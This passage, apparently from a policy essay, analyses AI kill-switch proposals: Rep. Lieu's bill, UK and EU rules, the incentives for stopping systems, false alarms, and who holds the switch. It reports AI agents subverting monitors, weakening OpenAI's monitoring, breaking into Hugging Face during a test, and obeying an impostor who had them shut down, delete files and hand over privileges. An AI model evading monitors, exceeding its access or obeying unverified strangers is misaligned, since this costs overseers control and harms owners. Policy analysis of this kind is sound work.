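- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- It causes a "loss-of-control scenario", which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights. None of these counts if it happens during structured testing.

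Once such an incident occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The department would also have to consider requiring companies to prepare milder measures, such as slowing the model down, limiting its users or computing, disabling one of its abilities, or moving essential work to a backup or an earlier version.

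The sponsors' two examples fit these definitions badly.

| Event | Would it allow an emergency order under the bill? |
|---|---|
| Researchers get past Fable 5's safeguards | Probably not. People bypassed the safeguards, and the model did not escape anyone's control |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Doubtful. The breach began during a test and mainly involved an unreleased model |
| Agents weaken OpenAI's monitoring during routine work, as it disclosed in October | Probably, if the company sells the model involved |
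| The office purchasing assistant keeps ordering from a fraudulent supplier | Arguably. The losses are small, but someone could say the assistant is pursuing an unintended goal |

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also points out the problem with the Hugging Face case. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. A court might accept this argument, but officials in an emergency would not want to wait for a ruling. The final row shows the opposite problem, since "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could, read literally, describe a great many ordinary software failures.

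After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed, which the department would then check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company would have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill sets no time limit on a shutdown and no test for restarting the system.

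A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily income of a company that earns $500 million a year from its models, but about 15% of the daily income of one that earns $50 billion. The larger company might decide to pay the fine while it fought the order, though the government could also sue it.

According to DW, the act would still rely on the cooperation of private companies. Officials would have trouble acting if a company refused. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an escaped system's electricity fast enough, and that the realistic route would be through the courts. It criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

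At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrived in January. If Congress does not, someone will have to introduce it again. Its prospects may then improve, because House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post and will control the House.

### Britain and the European Union

A proposed amendment in Britain concerned government power to give orders to data centres. The government could use such a power without the developer's cooperation, which could help if the developer refused to act or had lost control of its system. But the power would apply only to machines in Britain, and a broad order could interrupt other customers' work in the same building. An order would also have to account for backup generators.

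The UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The rest of the quotation in the title places those superintelligences in the United States. Britain might still want a switch to stop a dangerous system running on its own territory, even though the switch could not stop an American system running on American machines.

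The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to build in a stop button or something similar. Companies that use these systems must suspend them if they have reason to think a system presents a serious enough risk. An AI system that controls a city's water supply would probably count as high-risk, but an office purchasing assistant probably would not.

Perez objects that the EU rule requires a button without specifying who may order someone to press it, what evidence they need or when the system may restart. An operator who saw the water pumps behaving strangely would have a button and a general duty to suspend the system, but might not know whether one odd reading was enough to justify pressing it or whether a manager could overrule the decision.

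### When stopping costs more than waiting

Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring off switches. Axios reports that President Trump has hinted that the means to stop AI systems already exist, saying that we "always have something to stop them". Public support may not last once a particular shutdown threatens people's work or a company's income.

A company might wait too long to stop a system if it expects to pay for only part of the damage. Suppose that stopping the system costs $100 million and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $10 billion. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1%, because 1% of $10 billion is $100 million. But if the company expects to pay only $1 billion of the damage, stopping is worthwhile for the company only if the chance is above 10%.

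| Who is deciding | Cost of stopping | Loss from a disaster | Stop if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everybody's losses | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |
| A company that counts only its own | $100 million | $1 billion | 10% |
| The same company, if it would also lose $100 million of business to a rival | $200 million | $1 billion | 20% |

If the risk were 5%, the company would keep the system running even though stopping it would be better overall. The fear of losing customers to rivals makes this worse. Those customers would still get a service, so most of that extra $100 million is a loss only to the company.

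Anthropic has acknowledged this competitive pressure. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the company said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, but that it would not pause alone because the "least cautious" developers might then catch up. Competition does not rule out every costly stop. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in 2026, though it kept selling its existing products.

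In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading developers admit outside evaluators and coordinate checkpoints as their models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, according to Perez. Cautious developers could then lose less ground to rivals, because they would all slow down together. But the proposal concerns the development of new models, and Perez found no leading developer whose safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running.

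Perez also had two language models from different developers independently classify about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. Of the 1,213 incidents Perez kept, about 80% involved no stop at all.

When someone could have stopped the system but did not, what they lacked depended on the type of harm. In cases of fraud, deepfakes or biased risk scores, people usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and other systems that acted physically or by themselves, people mostly lacked the means to intervene. A law that gives someone authority would therefore help more with fraud than with a runaway robot.

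The 80% figure probably overstates how often people fail to act, because a system that someone stops before it does harm may never enter the database. Perez also found that stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous. People may more readily stop a machine that is visibly doing something than one that produces a misleading score.

A person in charge of the switch may not use it well. People tend to trust automated systems even when the systems are wrong, and their attention fades when they rarely need to intervene. Perez cites Ben Green, who studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they made the algorithms look legitimate by relying on checks that people could not perform. A tired employee watching the purchasing assistant might miss the fraud despite being able to stop the assistant, and would then be easy to blame.

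### False alarms and unclear triggers

In the earlier calculation, someone who counted everybody's losses would stop the system at a 1% risk. Even if they estimated the risk correctly every time, 99 of every 100 shutdowns at that risk would turn out to be unnecessary. Officials who followed this rule would face criticism after nearly every order, and would probably start waiting for stronger evidence. An official who expected blame for a disaster but not for a shutdown might instead order too many shutdowns.

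Anthropic argues that if a narrow way around a model's safeguards justified withdrawing it, the same standard would halt essentially all new models, since nobody can make their safeguards perfect. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* similarly observes that all software has flaws that need patching, and asks whether the government can now shut down an American AI developer whenever a flaw appears.

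Milder measures make false alarms less costly. If disabling one ability would prevent the same $10 billion disaster for $10 million, it would be worth doing even if the risk of the disaster were only 0.1%. This is the best argument for the range of responses in Lieu's bill. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) recommends looking for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident. To choose it, officials have to know where the incident comes from, who controls the relevant switch and how to contact them, so someone needs to collect this information before an emergency.

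A clearer trigger for a shutdown would also help. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) argues that lawmakers want kill switches but have left "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when. Since June, Anthropic has been drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating ways around a model's safeguards. The scale measures how much new ability a technique gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how much skill it takes and how easily others could find it. The technique reported in June would score low for new ability.

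This scale would be useful for deciding whether to withdraw a model that people might misuse. It would be much less useful for a system that was disobeying its operators, since nobody has to bypass its safeguards. Developers would also have a stake in how their own products score, so Perez wants regulators and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence.

The 15-day reporting deadline in Lieu's bill may also be too long, because officials can issue an emergency order only after they learn of an incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and out again well within 15 days, so a company could meet the deadline and still tell the government after the damage was done.

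### Dependence on the system

Shutting down an AI system can itself do harm when hospitals, banks or power companies rely on it. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". They describe the sort of scenario that inspires kill-switch bills, in which a rogue AI disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers. Ordering the developer to shut it down would then achieve little, because the developer would be locked out.

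Lieu's bill would require officials to consider whether the measures they demand could disrupt critical infrastructure, and it mentions moving essential work to backups. This partly answers the objection, provided that backups exist and staff know how to use them. However, the bill does not require hospitals and banks to have backups. Without them, the risk of disruption will give officials a strong reason to leave a suspect system on.

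Supporters reply that a dependable off switch would make companies more willing to adopt AI. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, compares the switch to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. This is plausible for a company choosing a new system, but the switch is less helpful to a company that has already dismissed the people who did the work.

### Whose control a switch secures

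Anyone who can stop a widely used AI system has power over the people who depend on it. Rozenshtein notes that the June order came during a long dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether officials acted out of spite, because the government neither published the order nor stated a standard for it.

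Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the government. The order was also a sudden change of policy, because the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models only ten days earlier. Some of its critics want the government to have some such power. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of powerful models by outside experts, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

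Courts, published standards and reports to Congress would make the power to order a shutdown harder to abuse, and Lieu's bill includes some of each. Speed would still conflict with review, because the bill would require a company to obey an order before contesting it. This is sensible if the system is dangerous, but a wrongful order could do most of its damage before a judge saw it.

An impostor could also order a shutdown. Perez describes an agent that received instructions from a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges, without checking who was asking. A purchasing assistant that stopped for anyone would not resist shutdown, but a competitor could easily sabotage it.

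Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a shutdown switch can worry a customer even when its holder is legitimate. The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) objected that Hegseth was trying to force a company to do work it had not agreed to. By then the military had used Claude to help plan the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and was using it in the bombing of Iran, with identifying targets as one stated purpose.

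On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

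In June, the government had relied on Anthropic's ability to withdraw its models, but in the Pentagon case it treated the company's influence over them as a threat. These positions are compatible if the government wants to decide for itself when a model runs. A commander who uses a model to choose targets has good reason to worry that its supplier might change it or turn it off, while people who fear autonomous weapons have equally good reason to want the supplier to be able to.

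The Pentagon could avoid the risk by running its own copy of a model on its own computers, where nobody outside could alter it. Its officers could still patch that copy, restrict it or cut its power. But Anthropic could no longer enforce the limits it had asked for, and ordering Anthropic to shut the model down would not affect the copy.
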